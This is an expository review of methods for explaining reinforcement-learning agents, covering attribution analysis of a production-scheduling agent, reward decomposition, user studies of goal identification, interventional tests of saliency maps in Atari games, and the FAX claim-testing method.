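Explaining probabilities would also account for the tiny attributions for some unproduced products, such as product 2, whose attributions are all below 0.0000001 in size. When an action's probability is almost zero, it barely changes with the inputs, however strongly they affect the logit. The tiny values for products 2, 4 and 6 therefore show little more than that the agent was very unlikely to choose them. The agent never made product 3 either, but its attributions reach −0.066, about as large as those of product 7.

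If the output was the action probability, some of the matches are also not independent. High stock of product 8 lowers the chance of making product 8, so it must raise the chance of making something else, and product 5 was the most common alternative. The −0.18 in one table and much of the +0.12 in another then reflect the same shift in probability.

### A second week

Fischer and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from week 42 of real production to check whether the results carried over. That week the agent made only product 4 (37 lots) and product 5 (30 lots). The rebuilt network disagreed with the original in two cases.

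Fischer and colleagues report that DeepSHAP again matched their hypotheses. For product 5, low stock, high 24-hour demand and a previous lot of the same product all favour production, which here directly supports the demand part of the criticality hypothesis. Product 4 fits less well because the effect of its own stock is ambiguous, and higher stock even seems to favour making more of it. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the criticality hypothesis but consider it consistent with the setup hypothesis. Demand for most products was close to zero, and the agent may have continued with product 4 to avoid a changeover.

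Fischer and colleagues conclude that Input x Gradient does not support the hypotheses in this week, although the attributions for product 5 fit them better than this verdict suggests. The hypotheses predict the sign of nine of the ten largest attributions for product 5, and eight match. For example, "product 4 came last" has −0.026 and the stock of product 5 has −0.016. One reason they give for their verdict is that the stocks of products 2 and 7 have opposite effects on products 4 and 5. But when an agent mostly chooses between two products, whatever makes one more likely usually makes the other less likely.

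The attributions for product 4 are harder to explain, because the agent made it more often than product 5, yet none of them exceeds 0.000000005 in size. An agent that is almost certain at every decision, either to make product 4 or not to, would produce such values, because the slope of the probability is then nearly zero. Attributions for the logits, or for the difference between the logits of products 4 and 5, could show whether this is the explanation.

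Fischer and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP over Input x Gradient for this agent. DeepSHAP matched their hypotheses more often, and its plots show high and low input values separately, while their Input x Gradient tables give one number per input. They note that DeepSHAP may be harder to explain to planners. Matching expectations more often makes a method more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the network.

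### From the case study to a workflow

Fischer and colleagues turn their procedure into a general workflow. They start from one that Tchuente, Lonlac and Kamsu-Foguem proposed in *A methodological and theoretical framework for implementing explainable artificial intelligence* (2024), which builds on a review of explainable AI in business. Its abstract describes six steps, while Fischer and colleagues divide it into eight phases:

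1. Identify the business question and how important it is to those involved.
2. Collect the data.
3. Prepare the data and document how.
4. Choose, train and validate the model.
5. Test the model on separate data.
6. Explain its outputs.
7. Check whether the explanations are robust, for example by comparing several methods.
8. Have experts in the field validate the explanations.

The last two phases have to be repeated regularly because conditions change after a model goes into use. Fischer and colleagues found this structure useful but wanted more detail on how to validate an explanation, so they added five phases.

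The first addition is weight extraction, which means obtaining the agent's network. If the original network is available and compatible with the explanation software, the methods can run on it directly. If only its structure and weights are available, the researcher can rebuild it, as Fischer and colleagues did with an agent trained in the Ray framework. If the structure is known but the weights are missing, they suggest creating a new network of the same shape. If only a record of states and actions exists, they suggest training a substitute, such as a random forest (a set of decision trees), to imitate the agent.

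A random forest that reproduces the agent's choices in new states would be a better guide to the agent than a network that does not. Fischer and colleagues expect the new network to be more informative than the random forest because it has the same structure as the agent, but networks with the same structure can compute entirely different functions.

The researcher then generates hypotheses from domain knowledge, the reward and descriptive statistics. These can be positive or negative relationships, such as "more stock of A lowers the chance of making A", and can refer to one another. If the model has no reward function, the researcher can use other assumptions about the model instead.

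Fischer and colleagues advise using more than one explanation method, for example one that depends on the network's internal structure and one that does not. They also recommend fixing random seeds, looking for outliers and, where possible, adding confidence intervals to the attributions. Their own study used methods that assign importance to inputs. They decided against counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to change for the agent to act differently, because they wanted to give planners a simple account of why the agent made a particular plan.

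In the falsification step, the researcher compares the attributions with the hypotheses. If they agree, the hypotheses become the interpretations that planners and managers receive. If they do not, the researcher moves on to the validity check.

**Validity check.** This phase has three possible outcomes, which Fischer and colleagues mark in green, yellow and red:

| Outcome | What the researcher does |
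|---|---|
| The hypotheses match the attributions | Communicates the explanation and continues to monitor the agent |
| The hypotheses match only partly | Consults domain knowledge and descriptive statistics. If these support the attributions, revises the hypotheses and tests them again, preferably on new data |
| The hypotheses do not match, even after a second look | Checks the assumptions of the attribution method and tries other methods. If the mismatch persists, consults developers about a fault in the agent |

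The order matters because a mismatch alone does not show where the fault lies. A researcher who blamed the agent immediately might retrain a sound one because of a poor attribution method, while one who always revised the hypothesis would never find a faulty agent. Testing the revised hypothesis on new data guards against the second error, because a prediction adapted to one set of attributions will naturally fit them. The stock of product 4 in the second week would have been a suitable case for this test, since it contradicted one hypothesis and was explained using the other only afterwards.

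### Stated limits and later work

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the workflow has no precise rule for when a deviation from a hypothesis is significant, and they suggest developing one modeled on statistical hypothesis tests. At present, experts compare plots and tables by eye and decide whether a value is too low or a pattern ambiguous. A rule fixed in advance would have settled, for example, whether −0.18 for the stock of product 8 was large enough to count. The workflow also lacks objective criteria for what makes a good hypothesis.

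The study did not measure the faithfulness of the attributions and leaves this to future research. It also describes the methods as primarily correlational and therefore unable to provide evidence of causal effects. This is true of causal effects in the factory, but slightly too broad for the network, because a gradient describes how a small change in an input affects the network's output.

They also did not test the explanations on planners, so it is unknown whether the interpretations help anyone understand the agent or decide when to trust it. *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) presents a case study of production planning with just-in-time logistics. It found that people of all age groups wanted AI-based assistance and strongly wanted the agent's recommendations to be explainable, but this does not show that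 they would benefit from explanations.

The workflow has also had little outside testing. No later scheduling study appears to have applied it or tested it on another agent. The study by Fischer and colleagues does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and its university record lists only the preprint.

The closest later work, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), applies gradients and SHAP to an agent that controls an industrial compressed-air system. It examines average SHAP values over many inputs, how SHAP values vary with an input's value, and single decisions. It also plots them over a control sequence. Such a plot would suit the scheduling agent, which changed products only six times. It could show whether the attribution for the stock of product 8 rose shortly before the agent switched to product 8, which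 a summary plot of all 103 decisions cannot show.

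## What agreement with the expected reward shows

Fischer and colleagues predicted that a high stock of product 5 would count against making more of it, and Input x Gradient gave this stock an attribution of −0.17. They derived this prediction from the agent's reward. Whether it holds also depends on what the agent learned, the attribution method and the network they analysed, so a match or a mismatch can have several causes.

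### Four premises behind one prediction

| Premise | How it could fail in the factory | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues the reward as expected | It ignores demand and refills the emptiest shelf | See what it makes when the product with the least stock has no demand |
| The attribution method is faithful | Input x Gradient gives zero to an important input whose value is zero | Change the input and run the network again |
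| The analysed network is the agent | The rebuilt network chooses a different product | Run both networks on the same states |
| The domain expectation is right | An expert misjudges what the reward favours | Calculate the reward of each choice in a simulation |

If all four premises hold, the attribution should have the predicted sign. A wrong sign shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. It arises because we cannot test hypotheses in isolation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Pierre Duhem argued that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses, according to the encyclopedia's *Pierre Duhem*. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from scientific theories to all claims to knowledge.

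The unexpected −0.06 for the stock of product 6 when making product 5 is an example. The agent may have learned something odd about product 6, the slope may be a poor guide to the agent's decisions, or the rebuilt network may differ from the original. The expectation is also doubtful, because product 6 had no demand and so its criticality was zero however much stock there was.

When Fischer and colleagues introduce their approach, they say that researchers can respond to a mismatch by revising the AI system or adding knowledge about the context. Their validity check later adds the attribution method as a possible cause. Neither passage mentions the rebuilt network, although it disagreed with the original in 5 decisions. The premise that the two networks make the same decisions is also the easiest to check. Researchers who study a neural network can test some of their premises separately,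 which makes the Duhem-Quine problem less severe for them than for many other scientists.

A match is also ambiguous, because an unfaithful method may return what experts expect. In the two-state factory, conditional removal gave demand and stock 0.25 each, although the network ignored demand. An expert who expected both to matter would have taken this as confirmation. Leavitt and Morcos report a similar problem with saliency maps, some of which hardly changed when researchers randomised the network. The maps emphasised edges, which people also find important in a picture, so they looked sensible whether or not they reflected the network. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that a test must separate the properties of the method from those of the system.

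### Predictions that allow either sign

The scheduling hypotheses make a match easier still, because they allow exceptions to most of their predictions.

| Input | Usual effect on the chance of making product X | Exception that Fischer and colleagues allow |
|---|---|---|
| X came last | Raises it, because the agent avoids a changeover | Lowers it if another product is critical |
| High stock of X | Lowers it, because X is not urgent | Can go with a higher chance if the agent continues with X to avoid a changeover |
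| High demand for X | Raises it | Can go with a lower chance if another product has higher demand |

Fischer and colleagues also use the order of production to explain attributions. For example, a previous lot of product 7 counts against making product 5, although the agent switched from product 7 to product 5. They consider this attribution consistent with the record because the switch happened only once, but the same switch could have explained a positive attribution.

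A simple calculation shows how much such exceptions weaken a test. Suppose that a useless method gives each of ten features a positive or negative sign by tossing a coin. If the hypotheses allow either sign for eight of the features, only two signs can be wrong. The method then passes with a probability of

(1/2)² = 1/4.

If the researcher fixes all ten signs in advance, the probability is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

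Suppose also that a faithful method would always pass. Passing the lenient test then multiplies the odds that the method is faithful, rather than tossing coins, by 4, and passing the strict test multiplies them by 1,024.

The difference grows if researchers try several methods, as the workflow recommends after a mismatch. With four coin-tossing methods, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%, under the lenient rules and about 0.4% under the strict ones. The workflow does not require researchers to try other methods as persistently after a match. Leavitt and Morcos warn of such "researcher degrees of freedom", the many choices during an analysis that can lead to a misleading conclusion.

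For product 5, eight of the ten largest Input x Gradient attributions had the usual predicted sign. If Fischer and colleagues had ruled out the opposite sign in all ten cases, signs chosen by coin toss would have had a 56/1,024 chance, or about 5.5%, of matching at least eight predictions.

These figures hold only if the signs are independent, which is unlikely for a network whose inputs are related. If the ten signs came in five pairs that were always right or wrong together, a coin-tossing method would have a 1/32 chance of passing the strict test, and its chance of at least eight matches would rise to about 19%. The calculation also compares the method only with coin tossing, and a method that always returns what experts expect would pass the strict test every time.

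### Separating calm and critical states

The exception for the previous product has a stated condition, which can make the prediction testable again. Before looking at the attributions, a researcher would choose a limit, such as a criticality of 0.7, and sort the decisions into two groups by whether any other product exceeds it. A previous lot of X should raise the chance of making X when no other product exceeds the limit, and lower that chance when one does. If every input has one permitted sign in each group, a method that picks signs at random again has only a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten right in either group.

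DeepSHAP already gives a separate value for every decision, so the researcher would only have to sort the existing results. In a few decisions, a previous lot of product 8 or product 1 had the opposite of its usual effect on making product 5. Fischer and colleagues do not report how critical the other products were in those decisions.

The reward supports a stricter prediction than theirs. Suppose the agent has just made product 5 and switches to product 8 because product 8 is critical. If it had just made product 1 instead, making product 5 would also have required a changeover, so product 5 would have been even less attractive. The previous lot of product 5 therefore counts in favour of making product 5 again, but the shortage of product 8 outweighs it. This holds as long as changing directly from product 1 to product 8 takes no more effort than changing from 1 to 5 and then from 5 to 8.

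The same reasoning applies to stock. The setup penalty may lead the agent to continue with a product even when shelves are full, but because the penalty does not depend on stock, it gives no reason for more stock to make the product more attractive. The exceptions describe what the agent does in certain states, whereas an attribution is supposed to isolate one input's contribution.

The two readings of the reward make opposite predictions for critical states, so the same data could support one and count against the other. Fischer and colleagues expect a negative attribution for the previous lot of X, while the stricter reading implies a positive one if the method changes only which product came last. The result for product 4 in the second week is still a mismatch on the stricter reading, because avoiding a changeover does not explain why higher stock would favour making more. The network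 may be using high stock as a sign that product 4 came last, since the two often coincide after a long production run.

### New data and expert review

Fischer and colleagues treat all 103 decisions as test data because their agent was already trained when they started. That may be reasonable for testing the agent, but they had studied the same decisions before they wrote their hypotheses. For example, the agent made product 1 only after product 5. Someone who notices this may predict that a previous lot of product 5 favours product 1, and attributions from the same week will probably agree. But in a week with different demand, product 1 might follow product 8 instead. This is less of a problem for the predictions that low stock and a previous lot favour a product, which follow from a reward the researchers knew without looking at the data.

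The workflow addresses this by retesting revised hypotheses, preferably on new data, and Fischer and colleagues tested theirs on a second week. New data can expose a pattern peculiar to the first week, but not an error common to both weeks, and they used the same agent, a rebuilt network and the same attribution methods each time. New data also doesn't help if the old exceptions can still explain an unexpected sign.

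The workflow also asks production planners and managers whether the interpretations are plausible. Planners can correct a mistaken expectation, for example if they know that a particular changeover takes almost no effort. But their approval shows only that an interpretation is plausible, and it adds little if they supplied the original expectations. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that people prefer explanations that fit their view of the world. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how this can lead to overtrust, as when a doctor follows flawed advice because the explanation agrees with the doctor's own understanding, even though the model works differently.

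### Splitting the Q-value by reward component

Reward decomposition tests the reward account more directly, by comparing actions according to the rewards that the agent expects from them. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into meaningful components and train the agent to estimate a separate Q-value for each. The total Q-value is their sum:

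Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where c stands for a component of the reward. Suppose that a scheduling agent has just made product 5 and estimates these values, which are negative because every component is a penalty:

| Component | Make product 8 | Make product 5 | Advantage of product 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | −3.0 | −6.0 | +3.0 |
| Low stock | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Setup effort | −3.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
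| Total | −7.0 | −8.5 | +1.5 |

The agent chooses product 8 because its total is higher. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the right-hand column a *reward difference explanation*. They also define a shorter version that lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the advantage in criticality is enough, because 3.0 is greater than 2.0. The claim "the agent switched to reduce criticality, despite the setup effort" would be false if product 5 had the better criticality value.

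Such a table could also show whether criticality or setup effort explains the four consecutive lots of product 5 in the scheduling study, by comparing that product with the next-best one.

The components are useful only if they describe the policy that the agent follows. In the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues use, each update moves Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺),

where r_c is the reward received for component c, s′ is the next state and a⁺ is the action with the highest *total* Q-value there. They prove that for small problems, where the agent can store every value in a table, each component converges to its correct value. An earlier method, HRA, instead lets each component assume that the agent will next take the action that is best for that component alone.

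They compared the methods in a small grid world, where they could calculate the correct values. The components had almost no error with their own method and large errors with HRA. When the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its component for gold predicted that it could still collect some gold later if it did not take the treasure, which would end the episode, but it never went to get the gold.

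Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. It received a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing, and *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning, for example by rewarding slow flight and progress toward the landing pad. Near the pad, the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the agent's decisions and the crash penalty had hardly any influence, although the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. The agent landed safely and consistently, so its performance did not reveal their mistake. Attributing its decisions to speed might not have revealed it either, because slowing down both earns a shaping reward and helps avoid the crash penalty.

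With HRA, the researchers found large positive Q-values for components that consist only of penalties, such as the high-speed penalty. A sum of penalties cannot be positive, so these values had to be wrong, and they traced the error to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. This sign test is stronger than the ones in the scheduling study because the expected sign follows from the component's definition rather than an expert's judgement.

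Reward decomposition does not show which inputs led to the estimates, and the agent has to learn the separate Q-values during training. Fischer and colleagues say it would make hypotheses easier to generate but cannot be used on an agent that is already trained.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) partly overcomes this restriction. A language model rewrites the reward code so that it returns each component separately. A simulator then computes what happens if the trained agent takes a certain action and follows its usual policy afterwards. Summing the discounted rewards for each component splits the Q-value without retraining the agent. Kim and colleagues apply this to an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks, and use DeepSHAP to explain the role of its inputs.

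Their approach requires a simulator. The simulated sums describe the rewards that the agent's actions lead to, while the components in the 2019 method are the estimates the agent bases its choice on. The two will differ if the agent misjudges the consequences of an action.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the 2019 method to show when the agent expects to collect each reward component. For the factory, this could show whether the agent accepts a changeover now to avoid a shortage several lots later.

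### Testing whether people can identify the reward

Even a faithful attribution with the expected sign may be consistent with several rewards, including one that only penalises empty shelves. A stricter test is to train agents on different rewards and check whether their explanations show which agent was trained on which reward.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend testing explanations with tasks whose answers researchers can check, such as identifying the agent's goal, predicting its next action, or finding a change in the state that would alter its choice. Many user studies only ask people how confident they feel or how well they understand an explanation. The answers may depend on the wording and on who takes part, and they measure opinions rather than what people can do with the explanation. Gyevnar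 and Towers would keep such questions but compare the answers with people's performance on a task. They also recommend a control condition without an explanation, which could use a plain description of the agent's next action instead.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the video game Ms. Pacman in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four deep Q-networks, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people recruited online saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals each agent had been trained on. Each participant answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, giving 400 answers per method. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

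| What participants saw | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% |
| A sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 28% |
| A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 24% |

The video was the only method that clearly beat guessing for every goal. Participants who saw the expected rewards recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, because it was the only one with negative rewards. They averaged about 30% for the other three goals. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network differed in which parts of the screen they treated as important for a goal.

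Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but fewer than a quarter of these answers were correct. When the explanation was a sentence naming the next action, very confident answers were correct only 21% of the time. Participants rated this sentence almost as helpful as the video for understanding the goal (3.50 versus 3.56 out of 5), although the video led to far more correct answers. The video was the only explanation for which accuracy broadly increased with confidence, apart from a handful of very unconfident answers.

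The study had no condition without an explanation, but the sentence naming the next action is close to the control that Gyevnar and Towers propose. The saliency maps did no better than this sentence. This does not show that the maps were unfaithful, since a map can correctly show what influenced one action without revealing the goal behind many actions. The video's success does not prove faithfulness either, because people may have recognised the goal from watching the agent play.

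Towers and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and there were only four questions per method and no attention checks after the initial comprehension questions. The agents also sometimes played badly, which may have made their goals harder to recognise. But Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used agents trained on different rewards and also found that people performed poorly despite high confidence.

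A similar test for the scheduling agent would need a second agent, such as one trained without the setup penalty. If planners could not tell from the attributions which agent had learned to avoid changeovers, the attributions would give them little reason to accept the setup hypothesis. Planners could also predict how much stock of product 5 would make the agent switch to another product, and the researchers could check these predictions by running the network.

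## Testing an explanation by changing the agent's state

If a scheduling agent switched to product 8 because stock was low, it should not switch when stock is high, and a researcher can raise the stock to check this. Atrey and colleagues proposed this kind of test for deep reinforcement-learning agents in a 2019 paper that also criticised the Seaquest claim about a misunderstood diver. They presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020.

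### What researchers had claimed from saliency maps

They first surveyed 90 papers and picked out 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. These 11 papers made 46 claims. In all 46, researchers treated the bright areas of the map as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. For example, one group wrote that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance", because the bright area moved from the cars to the mileage counter shortly before the agent reached its target.

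Only 3 of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. One was about the Seaquest agent that kept suffocating. The other two came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents had memorised their moves. They tested this by changing the state of each game, and the suspicion would have been wrong if the agents had adapted. In Ms. Pacman, they placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left-hand end, as before, and failed to clear the ships.

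Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims:

{concepts} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. Put in the fixed form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle so that the ball flies towards the tunnel. An observer can check the behaviour directly, but can test the representation only through its consequences. The researcher still has to decide how often the ball must go towards the tunnel to count as aiming, because the form does not specify this.

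### Changing the picture and changing the game

Many saliency methods blur or mask part of the picture and measure how much the network's output changes. But the game would never draw a picture with a blurred patch, so the network's response to it may mean little. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game state, such as the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, and let the game draw the new picture. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set these positions.

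They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Noise that people cannot see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | A mirror image of the scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player's figure somewhere else |

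A "fat-hand" change affects more than the feature the researcher wants to change. A semantics-preserving change is the most useful for testing a claim about tunnels, because it changes the tunnel's position but keeps it a tunnel.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They watched the agents play, noted striking patterns in the saliency maps and turned these into three hypotheses. They tested each hypothesis with Jacobian maps, which use gradients; perturbation maps, which blur small regions; and object maps, which mask whole objects.

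In one frame of Breakout, the tunnel was highly salient. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, expecting the tunnel to stay about as salient if the agent recognised tunnels in general. It became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the earlier pattern did not reappear around the tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel's salience depended heavily on its location.

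**The Amidar score.** The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the agent's own figure. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could memorise a route and use the score to tell how far along it is. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 samples:

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between changes in reward and in object salience |
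|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced with a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 |

All four changes altered the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the salience of the score followed almost the same course as before. The correlations are weak, with the largest accounting for less than 8% of the variation, although all but one (0.041) are statistically significant. Some of the correlation may also arise because the researchers set salience to zero and froze the reward once an agent had died.

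Atrey and colleagues conclude that similar maps can accompany very different behaviour. But the experiment also supports part of their hypothesis. Changing only the displayed score changed the agent's results, so its play did depend on the score. The maps correctly highlighted the score but could not show what the agent used it for. The agent may have used the score to follow a memorised route, or a score that counts down may have been too unfamiliar for it to play well.

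In Amidar, enemies near the agent seemed more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid close enemies. The researchers measured distance and salience in 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer and farther away. In the table, a negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient.

| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, ordinary play | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
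|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The paper prints −0.298 for enemy 2 in the object maps, but the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits −0.03 for 1,000 frames.

Atrey and colleagues report no correlation even in ordinary play, and take this to suggest that recordings alone are sometimes enough to show that a hypothesis is false. The lack of correlation roughly holds for the object maps, except for enemy 4. In the perturbation maps, however, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, and after the intervention the pattern remained only for enemy 1, where it was weaker. A researcher who had only recordings and perturbation maps could have thought the hypothesis was confirmed. This is a better argument for intervening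 than the one in the paper. The experiment did not measure whether the agent avoided the enemies, so that part of the hypothesis remains untested.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent and find hypotheses, and other evidence to explain its behaviour.

### When salience does not follow the change

The Breakout test assumes that salience should stay the same when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues argue that a trained network no longer changes, so if it has learned to recognise tunnels, the link between tunnels and salience should hold everywhere. But a network with fixed weights can still respond differently to two tunnels. If the agent met tunnels mostly on one side during training, it may have learned to respond only to those. A tunnel moved to the other side would then lose its salience because the network ignores it, and the map would be faithful.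 The Ms. Pacman agent that ignored the extra pellet shows that agents can generalise this poorly.

Measuring the agent's behaviour as well as its saliency map would help to separate these explanations:

| After the tunnel moves | The agent still aims at it | The agent no longer aims at it |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel still salient | The claim survives | Salience does not indicate aiming |
| Tunnel no longer salient | The map misses something the agent uses | The agent generalises poorly, or never aimed at tunnels |

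The Breakout experiment measured salience but not aim, so it cannot distinguish between the two outcomes in the bottom row. It does count against the claim that a tunnel attracts the agent's attention wherever it is. The wording in one of the paper's captions is more careful than in the main text: the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels".

To measure aim, a researcher could count how often the ball enters the moved tunnel and compare this with how often it reaches the same spot when there is no tunnel. The researcher should also check that the agent still returns the ball normally. If it doesn't, the altered scene may have confused it, and its failure to aim would be weak evidence about how it responds to tunnels.

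Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes work less well on agents with a memory, because earlier changes can affect later decisions.

### Splitting a written explanation into claims

In the Atari experiments, people wrote the hypotheses and designed the changes. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) leave both tasks to a language model. Their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), is for systems in which a language model answers users' questions about another model by running explanation tools like SHAP and describing the results in plain language. Such a system can turn a doubtful attribution into a fluent, confident explanation.

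FAX therefore treats the first draft of an explanation as a set of hypotheses. The language model tests them in four steps:

1. It splits the draft into separate claims, such as "the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron".
2. It notes the evidence for each claim. A claim that rests only on SHAP, on a summary of the episode or on general knowledge needs a test.
3. It plans up to three tests per claim and specifies which result would count against the claim.
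4. It runs the tests on the agent and labels each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

The final explanation keeps the corroborated claims and drops or rewrites the refuted ones. It leaves out inconclusive claims or marks them as uncertain.

The tests use *state editing*, which changes chosen inputs, such as the amount of wood the agent carries, and runs the network to see which action the agent takes. They also use a counterfactual search, which looks for a small change that alters the action and accepts it only after running the network to check. SHAP can be used to find claims to test but not to confirm them, because its attributions do not show what the agent would do in any particular state. The tests follow Popper's criterion of falsifiability, which Kim and colleagues cite.

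In one of their examples, a claim counts as refuted if the language model removes the supposedly critical feature and the action stays the same. This is the right test for the claim that the agent would have acted differently without the feature. It is too strict for the claim that the feature contributed to the decision, because removing the feature may lower the action's score but still leave it the highest. State editing also returns the scores, so the language model could check whether the action's score fell.

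State editing also differs from what Atrey and colleagues did in Toybox, because it changes some of the numbers the agent receives without the game recalculating the rest. An edit could put iron in the agent's inventory while its list of achievements still shows that it has never collected any. Kim and colleagues want tests on impossible states to count as inconclusive, but the language model has to detect that the state is impossible.

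### Testing FAX on three agents with different rewards

To measure whether this helps, Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which uses a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They trained three agents with different rewards. Diamond Seeker earns extra reward for progress towards diamonds, Item Hoarder earns extra for a large inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. An explanation based only on general knowledge of the game will therefore often be wrong. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question. Ten of the questions are about why the agent does something, 11 about what it would do if something changed, 10 about when it would take a certain action, and 10 about its plans.

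To score an explanation, a language model derives five predictions from it. Each prediction specifies a change to the state and the action the agent should then take. The agent runs in each changed state, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model without explanation tools | 0.14 |
| FAX's planning and drafting, without claim tests | 0.17 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of claim tests | 0.18 |
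| Language model with free use of the tools | 0.18 |
| Output of several tools, shown directly | 0.20 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

The row for general reflection matters most because FAX rewrites its draft after testing it, and rewriting alone might have improved the explanation. In the reflection variant, the language model reconsidered the same drafts without testing any claims. When Kim and colleagues scored the versions side by side, FAX scored 0.40 and reflection scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts. FAX did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios and worse in 4. Every method that used a language model scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so readability did not reveal these differences.

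However, a language model writes the test questions from the explanation it is judging, so the questions differ between explanations. An explanation that describes a few simple reactions may get easier questions. This could favour FAX, because its explanations can report how the agent responded to edits that FAX has just tested. If the evaluator then picks the same edits, a correct prediction only repeats a known result. In a separate evaluation on three tabular data sets, Kim and colleagues gave less weight to predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they describe no such correction for the game. They acknowledge that a fixed set of test states for all explanations would complement their score.

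They also acknowledge that they did not include a control method that queries the agent as often as FAX does but without targeting particular claims. They did not compare the scores with those of a simple rule predicting that the agent never changes its action after an edit, which might do well if many edits have no effect. The same language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote both the explanations and the tests. With a smaller evaluator from the same family, FAX still came first, but its score fell to 0.28, against 0.17 for the next best method. No people took part, so it is unknown whether the explanations would help a person predict the agent's behavior.

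A score of 0.46 means that more than half of the predictions were wrong. It does not mean that more than half of the statements in the explanations were false, because the evaluator can draw a wrong prediction from a true statement.

The results on tabular data show why the unusual rewards were necessary. On data sets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. Language models have already learned a good deal about these subjects, so a high score may reflect the evaluator's and explainer's prior knowledge rather than the explained model's behavior.

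### An illustration: the switch to product 8

A test of this kind would suit the claim that the scheduling agent switched from product 5 to product 8 because product 8 was running short. Fischer and colleagues did not run such a test, so this example is only an illustration.

1. Take the state in which the agent decided to switch, with all 33 inputs, and confirm that the original network chooses product 8.
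2. In a simulation of the factory, add units of product 8 to the buffer until the stock will last more than 24 hours.
3. Recalculate every input that depends on this stock. The 24-hour net demand falls to zero, the demand for the rest of the planning period also falls, and the fill level of the buffer rises.
4. Run the network again and record the scores of all eight products.

The prediction is that the switch disappears and the agent makes product 5 again, which needs no changeover.

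| Choice after the change | What follows |
|---|---|
| Product 5 | The claim survives |
| Product 8 | The claim is false, because the agent switches even with plenty of stock |
| Another product | The shortage mattered for choosing product 8, but the agent had another reason to leave product 5 |

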